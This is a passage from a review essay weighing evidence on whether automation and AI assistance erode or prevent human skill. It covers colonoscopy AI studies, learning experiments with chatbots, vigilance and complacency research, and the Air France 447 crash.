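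A year later, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reported no such fall in Norway. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before the doctors had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. Six of the doctors were experienced, having each done more than 1,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of patients before they had AI, 26.7% while they used it and 27.2% afterwards. Neither change was statistically significant. Three of the six did worse in the last phase than in the first, and three did better. The seven less experienced doctors did not get worse either, but they were still learning, and ordinary improvement over two years could have hidden some loss. Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo worked on both studies,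 so the conflicting results did not come from opposing research groups.

In the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the patients they examined with AI in the three months after it arrived, which was also below the 28.4% they had found before they had it. This is a problem because, if AI helps doctors find more adenomas, as most trials suggest, the rate with AI should have been higher than before unless something else had changed. The later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the doctors had become worse and the AI made up for only part of the loss. They point out that such a decline could also have made AI look better than it is in earlier trials, because the doctors working without it may have been below their usual standard.

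A comparison group of centres that never received the AI would have helped to decide between these explanations, especially because Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres then had room for more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The later patients were slightly younger, which would tend to lower detection, but more of them were men, which would tend to raise it. The researchers did not know why the doctor had ordered the examination for more than a third of all patients, and they had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. If the doctors were busier and looked less carefully, they would have found fewer adenomas with or without AI.

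The fall was also uneven, and was largest at the centre that started with the highest detection rate, 39.7%. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that an unusually high rate tends to fall back towards the average anyway. Detection rates fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 male doctors, the latter a change small enough to be due to chance. With so few doctors, a handful of them can account for much of the result.

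The Norwegian study avoids some of these problems because it was planned in advance and compared each doctor with themselves. But it too had no group of doctors who went without AI throughout, and the mix of patients changed between phases. AI also made no measurable difference to the experienced doctors while they were using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some of them may have been reluctant to rely on it, and some found its sound signal disturbing. Doctors who largely ignored the AI would have had little chance to become dependent on it.

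The two studies also counted different things. Budzyń and colleagues counted laboratory-confirmed adenomas of any size. Pedersen and colleagues counted polyps that the doctor judged to be at least 5 mm across, whether or not they were adenomas. If doctors who are used to AI mainly miss very small growths, this would lower the Polish count but not the Norwegian one. The Polish data weakly support this explanation, because the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). Advanced adenomas are rare, though, so a study of this size could easily miss a change.

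The two results are also closer than "deskilling" and "no deskilling" suggest. Pedersen and colleagues planned enough colonoscopies to have a good chance of detecting a change of five percentage points. A rough calculation from their counts for the experienced doctors gives a fall of 1.1 points between the first phase and the last, with a 95% interval from a fall of 4.9 points to a rise of 2.7. The Polish interval is a fall of 1.6 to 10.5 points. If the two measures were comparable, a real fall of roughly two to five points would be consistent with both studies.

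Timing may explain the rest. Pedersen and colleagues note that they tested doctors after the AI had gone, whereas the Polish doctors were alternating between days with AI and days without it. They suggest that the effect may wear off once the AI is no longer there.

If they are right, the Polish result may not be a loss of skill in the sense that P3 requires. The doctors did 648 colonoscopies without AI in those three months, not many fewer than the 795 in the three months before. People who have practised for an average of 27 years are unlikely to forget a fifth of what they can do in three months while still practising regularly. Budzyń and colleagues themselves blame over-reliance, with doctors paying less attention and making less effort when the AI is off. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they had AI. Such a habit could harm patients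 as much as a lost skill would, but the remedy would be different, because a doctor who has stopped looking carefully needs a reason to start again, and not necessarily more training.

### Later evidence on colonoscopy

A larger study from Japan also found no decline. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed doctors at one hospital in Yokohama for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. They analysed 4,712 colonoscopies, half with AI and half without, matched so that the patients were similar. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors took part. Those who started with high detection rates kept improving in the rooms without AI, and those who started with low rates showed no significant change.

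These doctors used AI and worked without it during the same period, as the Polish doctors did, so timing cannot explain why the two results differ. But the study covered a single hospital, and some of the researchers had helped to develop the AI system. Pedersen and colleagues add that three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the study the first robust evidence that long-term use of AI doesn't deskill doctors. That claim is too strong, because nobody knows how much the same doctors would have improved without AI. The editorial also attributes the Polish decline mainly to less experienced doctors, although every doctor in that study was highly experienced.

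The patients in the two kinds of room may also have differed. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East point out that doctors in the Japanese study found significantly more invasive cancers without AI than with it, and suggest that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answer that the numbers were small, 31 cancers against 16, and that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so doctors probably didn't need AI to see them. They think it more likely that the two groups of patients differed in ways the matching had missed. This is a reasonable defence of the AI, but it also weakens the study as evidence about anything else. The team accept that studies of deskilling in colonoscopy have differed too much in period, population and method for a definite conclusion.

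The largest recent study has a proper comparison group, but it did not test how well the doctors with AI would have done without it. The US Veterans Health Administration gave AI to 42 of its facilities and compared them with 97 others, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the rest. The study's first author, Jason Dominitz, treats the deskilling of experienced doctors as an open question. The Veterans Health Administration could have largely answered it by switching the AI off for a few weeks at some of the 42 facilities.

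Sánchez's (2026) review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, classes evidence as a "signal" when it comes from a single study or from designs that leave room for other explanations. The Polish result is in that class. The Polish study was the only one of the nine Sánchez appraised in detail that looked at doctors' unaided skill after using AI, and the Norwegian and Japanese results make its finding look even weaker.

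### How quickly a lost skill returns

Losing a skill would matter much less if people could recover it within minutes. Researchers know less about recovery than about decline. The airline staff whom Wiener and Curry interviewed believed that copilots regained their flying skills, but nobody measured how long this took. Tatel, however, cites research on military tasks, such as operating a tank's gun or missile launcher, where simple refresher exercises often failed to restore soldiers' knowledge of the procedures.

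Skill loss is hard to measure partly because the tests themselves give people practice. Someone who is out of practice may do badly on the first attempt and much better by the fifth, so a study that averages all five attempts will underestimate the loss. *Procedural skill retention and decay* lists this mixing of retention with relearning among the problems that future research needs to solve. It is a serious problem for P3, since someone who takes over from a failed machine may get only one attempt. A pilot who misjudges the missed approach point in flight isn't helped by the fact that they would get it right after an hour in a simulator.

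Nobody knows whether the Norwegian doctors' colonoscopy skills declined and then recovered, because Pedersen and colleagues did not test them without AI during the phase in which they were using it. To find out, researchers would have to measure the same doctors without AI before, during and after a period of using it. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors would switch between working with AI and without it in a random order.

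### Which skills fade

People almost certainly lose skills they stop using completely, and lose more as time goes on. The evidence is weaker for experienced people who work alongside a machine, because they usually keep some practice and had learned the skill very well. For them, P3 is most credible for cognitive skills such as remembering a procedure, keeping track of a changing situation and diagnosing a fault. The accountants who forgot how to do routine tasks after a decade with an automated system fit this pattern. The most detailed evidence comes from pilots, but it consists of one experiment on complete disuse and another with 16 people and no earlier measurements, so the size of the loss is largely unknown.

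Hand-eye skills seem to become less precise without disappearing, so Bainbridge's plant operator who overcorrects is not the best example for her argument. There is better evidence for her points about operators who can no longer recall how the plant behaves or form a picture of what it is doing. These are also the skills people need most when a machine fails in a way nobody expected.

The evidence doesn't yet show that using AI leads to a lasting loss in doctors' visual skill at spotting growths during a colonoscopy. One study found a worrying decline that has several other possible explanations, and two found no decline but could have missed a modest one. A hospital that uses AI would be wise to test its doctors without it from time to time, rather than discover a decline when the system is down.

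## Do newcomers learn a skill if the machine already does the work?

All 16 Boeing 747 pilots in Casner and colleagues' experiment had once practised navigating without a flight management computer, however rusty they later became. A pilot who has the computer from the first day of training may never learn to navigate without it. This possibility is the other half of P3 and the source of Bainbridge's worry about later generations of operators.

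A skill that never forms is a different problem from one that fades. A rusty pilot can take a refresher course, but a newcomer must learn from the beginning. The rusty pilot also remembers flying without the computer and may notice feeling less sure than before. A newcomer who has always used the machine has no earlier performance to compare with and can easily mistake the machine's good results for their own ability. Ke and colleagues called the failure to develop a skill "never-skilling" in the title of a 2026 paper on medical education.

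Newcomers are easier to study than veterans because researchers can find people who all lack a skill, let a random half learn it with AI, and then test everyone without AI. Researchers have run several randomised experiments on newcomers, but few on experienced pilots and doctors. However, most of the experiments on newcomers lasted little more than an hour.

### Programmers learning a new library

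In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers to learn Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) for writing programs that do one job while waiting for another to finish. None had used Trio before, though more than half had been coding for at least seven years. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run. Everyone had instructions and could search the web, and a randomly chosen half also had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution on request.

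Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the programmers who'd had the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. Anthropic sells AI for coding, so it had no obvious interest in this result. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill people most need to supervise code written by AI. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors (a median of three, against one for the AI group) and had to fix them. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

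Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the AI | Programmers | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
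| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

By a rough calculation from these figures, the 12 programmers who used the AI to understand the library averaged 69% on the quiz, and the other 12 averaged 33%. People without AI scored about as well as the first group. Programmers who typed out the AI's code by hand did no better than those who pasted it.

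The groups are tiny, though, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant. Someone curious about Trio will probably ask more questions and remember more of the answers. So the experiment is good evidence that having the AI reduced learning on average, but it doesn't show whether the programmers who delegated everything would have learned more by asking for explanations. The participants also earned a flat fee and had no job that depended on knowing Trio. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with coding agents, which need even less human participation than a chat assistant.

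### School mathematics

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. In an earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, they explain that each class had four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised problems, and then they took an exam on very similar problems without books or laptops. During the practice, some classes had only their books and notes, others had a chatbot that worked much like ChatGPT, and the rest had a tutor built on the same model, GPT-4. The researchers gave the tutor the correct solutions and the teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructed it to give hints but not answers.

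Practice scores were 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot than with books and notes alone, and 127% higher with the tutor. In the exam, pupils who'd had the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who'd never had AI, a loss of about five percentage points from the latter group's average of 32%. Pupils who'd had the tutor did about as well as those without AI. The tutor's hints apparently prevented the harm, but these pupils had learned no more than their classmates with textbooks, despite scoring more than twice as high in practice.

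The ordinary chatbot was also often wrong. The pupils' most common message was "What is the answer?", and when the researchers sent it that message repeatedly, it answered correctly only 51% of the time. Pupils might therefore have learned mistakes from it. But Bastani and colleagues found only weak evidence that its errors on a practice problem hurt pupils on the matching exam problem, and concluded that pupils had mainly used the chatbot as a crutch. That conclusion is probably right, but the comparison with the tutor doesn't prove it, because the tutor both withheld answers and had the correct ones.

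The pupils with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam than they would have otherwise. This supports the worry that newcomers don't notice what they fail to learn. Shen and Tamkin's programmers were more aware of it. Those who had AI rated their own learning lower than those who didn't, and some said they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. They had learned other libraries before, so perhaps they knew what it feels like to understand one.

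### Giving up sooner

People also fail to learn if they stop trying. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three online experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who'd had the AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%. There was no penalty for wrong answers, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

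Part of that gap probably came from how the researchers selected their data. They excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could have the AI solve those problems for them. This removed 43 people from the group without AI and only six from the group with it, which left more weak mathematicians in the AI group. In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues screened people with a short test before anyone had AI. The gap in solving narrowed, with people who'd had AI solving 71% of the problems and the others 77%. The difference in skipping (10% against 7%) could have been chance. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, gave clearer results. People who'd had AI solved 76% of the final problems and skipped 8%, while the others solved 89% and skipped 1%.

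Even these figures may be too high. Liu and colleagues asked people not to use AI on the final problems, but people working at home can ignore that request. In two of Shen and Tamkin's trial runs with online workers, 35% and then about 25% of those who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. If some people in Liu and colleagues' comparison group had their own chatbot open throughout, that group would have looked more capable than it was.

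Most of these adults had also learned fractions long ago, so the experiments are better evidence about effort than about whether a new skill forms. Liu and colleagues suggest that fast answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes working alone feel harder afterwards. This would matter a great deal to a beginner, who has to get through many hard problems before they become easy. But the researchers tested people immediately, and nobody knows whether the effect lasts until the next day.

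### Newcomers who learned more with AI

Ordinary chatbots do not always hurt learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. They let a random group use ChatGPT or any other AI. On a test right afterwards, taken without AI, this group scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged about 56%. A week later the group was still 5.1 points ahead, and its members wrote better-styled and more relevant essays without AI. Students with access to AI broke the rules more often on the first test, but Contractor and Reyes calculate that this explains at most a modest part of the gain.

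The AI took over a different part of the work here than in the Turkish classrooms, where solving the problem was the exercise and the chatbot could do it. The undergraduates with AI spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching, so they had more time to learn the facts and concepts that the test covered. They also used the AI more often to explain ideas than to draft text. Knowing how carbon capture works is quite different from being able to handle a failure, so this result is less relevant to P3 than the programmers' trouble with debugging.

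A workplace study also points to lasting gains. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a study of 5,172 customer support agents whose company introduced an AI that suggested replies during live conversations. The agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and newer and less skilled agents gained the most. When the AI went down, agents who had been using it kept some of their improvement. Less experienced agents also seem to have picked up some of the best agents' ways of communicating. An outage is close to the situation in P3, because the machine has failed and the person must carry on alone. But the study covered only one company, and the outages were not a planned test of what individual agents had learned.

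Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Wiles and colleagues in which other office workers, non-technical consultants, could do data science with AI but not without it. Wiles and colleagues compared the AI to an exoskeleton. The consultants hadn't lost any skill, but they hadn't learned data science either.

The best result for AI in medical training comes from a Polish study. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI and three who had learned without it. In each doctor's first 1,000 colonoscopies after training, all done without AI, the doctors trained with AI found at least one adenoma in 35.5% of patients, and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also found sessile lesions, which are flatter growths, in 12.5% of patients, compared with 7.1% for the others.

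The study included 6,000 patients but only six doctors, which is a small sample for a question about doctors. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in adenoma detection is narrow, at 2.9 to 7.6 percentage points, but the calculation treats every patient as separate evidence. Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%. If trainees vary that much, two groups of three could easily differ by five points whatever their training. Nobody assigned the doctors to their training at random, and they may have had different mentors.

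The less experienced doctors in Pedersen and colleagues' Norwegian trial showed no clear lasting benefit from using AI. They found polyps of 5 mm or more in 31.9% of patients before they had AI, 39.5% while they used it and 36.3% after they lost it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the first and last figures were practically the same. Three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest lasting gain or loss.

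### Replacing effort or giving feedback on it

Much of this disagreement can be explained by whether the AI does the work that would have taught the skill or gives people feedback while they do it. A pupil who copies an answer skips the exercise, but a trainee who sees a box appear around a fold of bowel still has to decide whether it is a polyp. Orzeszko and colleagues think that even the AI's false alarms may have helped, because checking them got trainees into the habit of looking carefully. A support agent who edits a suggested reply sees how the customer reacts, then tries again with the next one. Bainbridge thought plant operators needed this kind of feedback too.

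This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it properly. Tsipursky calls it a hypothesis because these studies did not compare the possible mechanisms. The closest test is Bastani and colleagues' comparison of the two chatbots, in which the one that gave hints avoided the harm but was no better than textbooks. Feedback also isn't enough if someone else acts on it. The programmers who kept asking the AI to check and fix their code got plenty of feedback but had the lowest scores.

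### An hour and a career

The clearest harm appeared in tests taken within about an hour of using the AI. Contractor and Reyes waited a week, and Orzeszko and colleagues followed doctors through 1,000 examinations each. These studies also differed in the skill, the tool and the quality of the design, so comparing them doesn't show that the harm wears off. A programmer who scores 50% on a quiz about Trio may need the library again next week and learn it properly, or may hand the job to the AI again. After a year, the gap between that programmer and a colleague who works without AI could have closed or become much wider.

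There is therefore good evidence for P3 in the short term, among newcomers whose AI does the exercise for them, but almost none over a career. None of these researchers followed people who learned a job with AI from the first day until they had to do it alone years later. Any prediction about young scientists who learn to analyse data this way lacks the same evidence.

Formal training may protect some newcomers in the meantime. The Polish doctors had to do at least 500 colonoscopies under supervision before they worked alone, with or without AI, so an experienced colleague could see what they missed. A junior programmer whose AI returns working code may have nobody checking whether they understand it.

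## Does watching a machine keep people ready to take over?

According to P4, watching an automatic controller is no substitute for practice, even if the operator watches for a whole shift and can see every reading and every adjustment it makes. This isn't obvious, because apprentices learn a good deal by watching, and the airline pilots in Casner and colleagues' experiment made fewer navigation errors if their thoughts wandered less.

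Watching a machine can leave an operator unprepared in several ways. The operator may stop paying attention and miss the failure. An attentive operator may notice it but have only a vague idea of what the plant was doing beforehand. Even an operator who notices the failure and understands the plant's state may lack the skill to control the plant, having had no practice.

The lost-practice argument concerns only poor performance caused by a lack of practice. Even an operator in full practice can get bored or lose track of the process. An experiment in which people who watch do worse than people who control therefore supports P4 only if inattention and a poor grasp of the situation don't explain the result.

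### Keeping watch

Bainbridge's claim that nobody can keep effective watch for more than about half an hour comes from Norman Mackworth's wartime research. Mackworth had people spend two hours watching a pointer that moved round a blank clock face in small steps, one a second. About 12 times every half-hour, the pointer moved two steps at once, and they had to report it. They missed about 15% of these double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that.

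These results are less extreme than Bainbridge's wording. At the end of two hours, people still caught nearly three-quarters of the double steps. But an operator who misses a quarter of a plant's failures is a weak safeguard, and real failures happen far less often than 24 times an hour.

Deskilling can't explain the decline, because noticing that a pointer has moved twice as far as usual takes almost no skill. The decline also didn't happen when people rested for half an hour between half-hour watches. An operator whose attention has drifted needs a break or an alarm, and more practice at controlling the plant wouldn't help much.

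Bainbridge thought that even operators who control a plant by hand may be just as bad as anyone else at noticing changes in readings they don't use for that work, though they will notice odd behaviour in the readings they do use.

### Complacency

Unlike Mackworth's watchers, who had only one task, most operators have several and may neglect the one that a machine seems to be handling. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested this with 40 people in a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. The participants had to steer and manage the fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for malfunctions in the aircraft's systems. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch.

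For some people, the routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low, throughout four 30-minute sessions. For others, its detection rate switched between high and low every 10 minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were catching far fewer of the malfunctions it missed than people with the changing routine were. When the researchers removed the steering and fuel tasks, leaving only monitoring, people caught the malfunctions very efficiently whether or not the routine's reliability changed.

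So people could spot the malfunctions, but didn't when they had other things to do. Parasuraman and colleagues called this complacency, which means checking a machine less than its failure rate warrants. A missed malfunction doesn't prove that someone checked too little, because a person with three jobs may sensibly give the least attention to the one a machine is doing, and will then occasionally miss something. But people with the changing routine had the same three jobs and caught more malfunctions, which suggests that the others could have caught more too.

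The single-task result seems to conflict with Mackworth's. One likely reason is that these sessions lasted only half an hour, and Mackworth's watchers also did well for about that long. Malfunctions also came far more often than they would in a real cockpit, so people had regular reminders that the automation was imperfect.

### Automation bias

Some machines advise a person instead of doing the job, and people can rely too much on the advice. Researchers call this automation bias. It leads to omission errors, where someone fails to act because the machine didn't flag a problem, and commission errors, where someone follows wrong advice. For example, a doctor using AI during a colonoscopy might overlook a growth because the AI didn't mark it, or remove a harmless fold of tissue because the AI did.

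Complacency is about how closely someone checks a machine, while automation bias is about what they decide when it gives advice. A complacent pilot may be looking at another screen when the autopilot goes wrong, but a doctor who removes the harmless fold because the machine marked it is looking straight at the fold. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice, since a doctor may overlook an unmarked growth for either reason. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) treats them as overlapping, with attention central to both.

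Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. They concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Automation bias can also affect teams, so a second person in the control room is not a complete remedy.

This is a problem for anyone who relies on human supervision, but it doesn't support the lost-practice argument. If experts in full practice also defer to a machine that is wrong, lost skill can't explain their deference. The problem is closer to the one in Bainbridge's checking argument.

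### Losing track of the process

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied what happens when a machine fails and people know it has failed. Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey. Some worked without help, some received advice from an expert system (a program that applies rules taken from experts), some approved or vetoed the program's choices, and some left every decision to it. Then the program failed, and the participants had to decide alone.

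People who understood the situation less well took longer to decide after the failure. How well people understood it depended partly on how much control they had kept. Those with more automation could still report the basic facts about the journey, which suggests that they had been paying attention, but they were less able to say what the facts meant for their goals. Endsley and Kiris thought this was most likely because they had been taking in information passively instead of using it to make decisions.

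The experiment supports what Bainbridge wrote about operators who haven't kept track of what the plant is doing. But it was far too short for anyone to forget how to choose a route, so it can't show that watching makes skills fade.

### What people learn by controlling

Wickens and Kessel came closer to testing P4. In their experiments, people either used a control stick to follow a moving target on a screen or watched an autopilot do it. Occasionally the system began to respond differently to the controls, and they had to report the change. Strauch recounts that people detected these failures better when they were controlling the system than when they were monitoring it.

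This could be because people with the stick had more information. They could feel that a movement that had worked a moment earlier no longer did, whereas those who watched had only the screen. If so, the difference would disappear as soon as both groups were watching.

In a further study, published in 1982, Kessel and Wickens found that people who had first controlled the system by hand were better at detecting failures when they later watched the autopilot than people who had only ever watched. But practice at watching did not make people better at detecting failures when they later controlled the system by hand. The people who had controlled the system had apparently learned how it behaves, and could use this knowledge even when they were only watching.

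This is good evidence that watching is a poor way to acquire the skill, but much weaker evidence about veterans, because the participants were learning a new system over a short period. An operator with 20 years of manual experience already knows how the plant behaves, and watching it every day might slow the forgetting. To find out, researchers could train three groups of operators to the same standard, have one group control the process, one watch it and one do neither for a year, and then test them all. If those who watched did no better than those who did neither, P4 would be as true of veterans as it seems to be of newcomers.

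### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation authority (BEA), gives a more complicated explanation than the one people often give, that the pilots had forgotten how to fly because the autopilot did it for them.

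The aircraft was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet at night. The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes earlier, leaving two copilots in charge. Ice crystals then probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings were wrong for at most about a minute, and the autopilot disconnected.

One copilot immediately took the controls, made large movements from side to side and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. Within a minute of the disconnection it was entering a stall, in which the air meets the wings at too steep an angle for them to hold the aircraft up. Pilots recover from a stall by pushing the nose down, but the copilot mostly kept pulling it up. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the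 disconnection and did not recognise the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot had disconnected.

The copilots were paying attention while the autopilot was flying, so inattention then did not cause this. They had been discussing the weather, had changed course two minutes earlier to avoid some of it, and reacted to the disconnection at once. Their attention failed only afterwards, when they had too much to deal with. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the disconnection and the long stall warning. During those 46 seconds, the second copilot was also reading out a series of failure messages, none of which showed that the airspeed readings were unreliable. BEA cites research showing that people under a heavy workload can fail to take in a warning sound, especially if it conflicts with what they see, and this is true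 even of a pilot in perfect practice.

Automation bias may have contributed too. The flight director display disappeared and reappeared several times, and at times it indicated a nose-up command. The BEA thinks it probably influenced the copilot, who may have trusted it over the stall warning.

The copilots also lacked a clear picture of what the aircraft was doing. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, one of them said that they had lost the speeds, but they seem not to have grasped how close they were to a stall, or that they had lost the automatic protection that normally prevents one. This is partly the out-of-the-loop problem, since a pilot who had been flying by hand would probably have known that the nose was about 2.5 degrees up and could have kept it there.

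The design of the aircraft also made the situation hard to understand. Its computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, but they did not display a message saying so. Later, whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the stall warning stopped, even though the aircraft was still stalling. Pushing the nose down could then restart the warning, so the right action seemed to make things worse. The captain had been out of the cockpit, and only for that reason knew the least about what had happened.

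Neither copilot had any in-flight training in flying by hand at high altitude, where the margin between normal flight and a stall is small, and neither had trained at that altitude for the loss of reliable airspeed readings. Both had practised that emergency in a simulator within the previous six months, but the exercise was set just after take-off and produced none of the failure messages they later faced. They had practised stalls early in their careers, at lower altitudes and when they expected the warning.

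The heavy-handed flying fits the lost-practice argument fairly well. Pilots would learn how gently to move the controls in cruise if they routinely flew by hand there, but the autopilot does that flying. The copilot at the controls had 807 hours on this type of aircraft and the other had 4,479, but those hours hadn't made up for the missing practice. However, BEA found no evidence that either of them had once been good at it and got worse. They appear never to have acquired the skill, so this was not deskilling.

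The copilots' failure to recognise the stall doesn't fit the argument so well. Pilots learn about stalls in their first few hours of training, and the copilots may have forgotten some of this. But BEA points out that pilots are unlikely to come close to a stall more than a few times in a career. Flying every flight by hand would give them hardly any more practice at recovering from one. Automation did not take this practice away, and only training could have supplied it.

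The BEA does mention one sign of a wider decline, an internal Air France safety report which found that some pilots, including long-haul pilots, flew poorly and that general aeronautical knowledge had declined notably. This makes deskilling more plausible as a background cause but doesn't show that the skills of the pilots in the accident had declined.

BEA compared 17 other incidents in which pilots lost their airspeed readings in conditions similar to those of Air France 447. These crews rarely used the correct procedure, and many thought the stall warning made no sense, but none of them crashed. BEA attributes the Air France copilot's excessive control inputs to surprise and emotional shock, made worse by the lack of practical training at high altitude.

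The pilots' lack of skill therefore contributed a good deal to the accident, but little of that lack can fairly be blamed on their losing skills they once had. The accident is better evidence that watching an autopilot doesn't teach people to fly at high altitude than that it makes them forget how.

### More active ways of watching

People do better if they take part in the work now and then. In 1996, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy used a simulation much like the one in the complacency experiment, but had some people do the automated monitoring task by hand for 10 minutes in the middle. After the task was automated again, these people caught more of the automation's failures than people who had never done it by hand. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) compared many ways of dividing a control task between a person and a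 computer. People recovered better from a failure if they had been doing some of the actions themselves.

These results support P4, because doing part of the work is what helped. They also suggest that a small amount helps a lot, at least with attention and keeping track of the process. Ten minutes at the controls is enough to remind someone that the machine misses things, but we shouldn't expect it to preserve a difficult skill for years.

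Designers could also try to keep people alert by giving them more failures to find. Parasuraman and colleagues' changing routine had roughly this effect. But Bainbridge thought that making a computer fail more often on purpose would be a mistake, because the operator would stop trusting it.

The machine could also stay in control while the person predicts what it will do next. An operator who decides how far they would open a valve, then sees what the controller does, gets some of the feedback that Bainbridge thought people need. The operator gets no manual practice but does exercise judgement about the plant. P4 may therefore be less true of cognitive skills than of manual ones, as long as people watch in this way. That would be welcome, since cognitive skills seem to fade most.

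It is difficult to get people to keep making predictions, because on most days a prediction makes no difference to how the plant runs. Some of the pilots Casner and colleagues studied had apparently got out of the habit of following the flight.

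## Does a more reliable machine make people worse at handling its failures?

If watching a machine is a poor substitute for practice, people should get worse at handling its failures as it improves. This is Appiah's paradox of partial automation, and it gives Bainbridge's argument its force.

A machine can improve by doing more of the job or by making fewer mistakes. Researchers call the share of the job a machine does its degree of automation. Its reliability is how often it does that share correctly. A gas alarm that has never missed a leak is very reliable but has a low degree of automation, because someone still has to find the leak and shut the valve. A robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck under the sofa every day has a high degree of automation but is unreliable. Much of the research is about the degree of automation, although people who worry about better machines usually have reliability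 in mind.

### Machines that do more of the job

Wickens and colleagues found no necessary trade-off in 2010, but a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey did find one. They call it the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. As Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, people with a higher degree of automation (DOA) perform better and have less work while the automation functions, but perform worse when it fails.

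The meta-analysis divides what a machine can do into four stages. At a chemical plant, these might be collecting temperature readings, working out from them that a pump is failing, choosing to open a bypass valve, and opening it. A machine has a higher degree of automation if it covers later stages or does more of the work within a stage.

For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions from least to most automated and checked whether people's results rose or fell in the same order. A correlation of +1 means that the two rankings matched perfectly, and −1 that they ran in opposite directions. These were the averages:

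| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness (knowing what the system is doing) | 11 | −0.29 |

The −0.34 describes how consistently people did worse with more automation, not how much worse, because too few of the experiments reported the size of their effects. Five of the nine experiments found worse performance after a breakdown. The average was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but only in a one-sided test, which tested only for harm. A two-sided test would give about 0.06.

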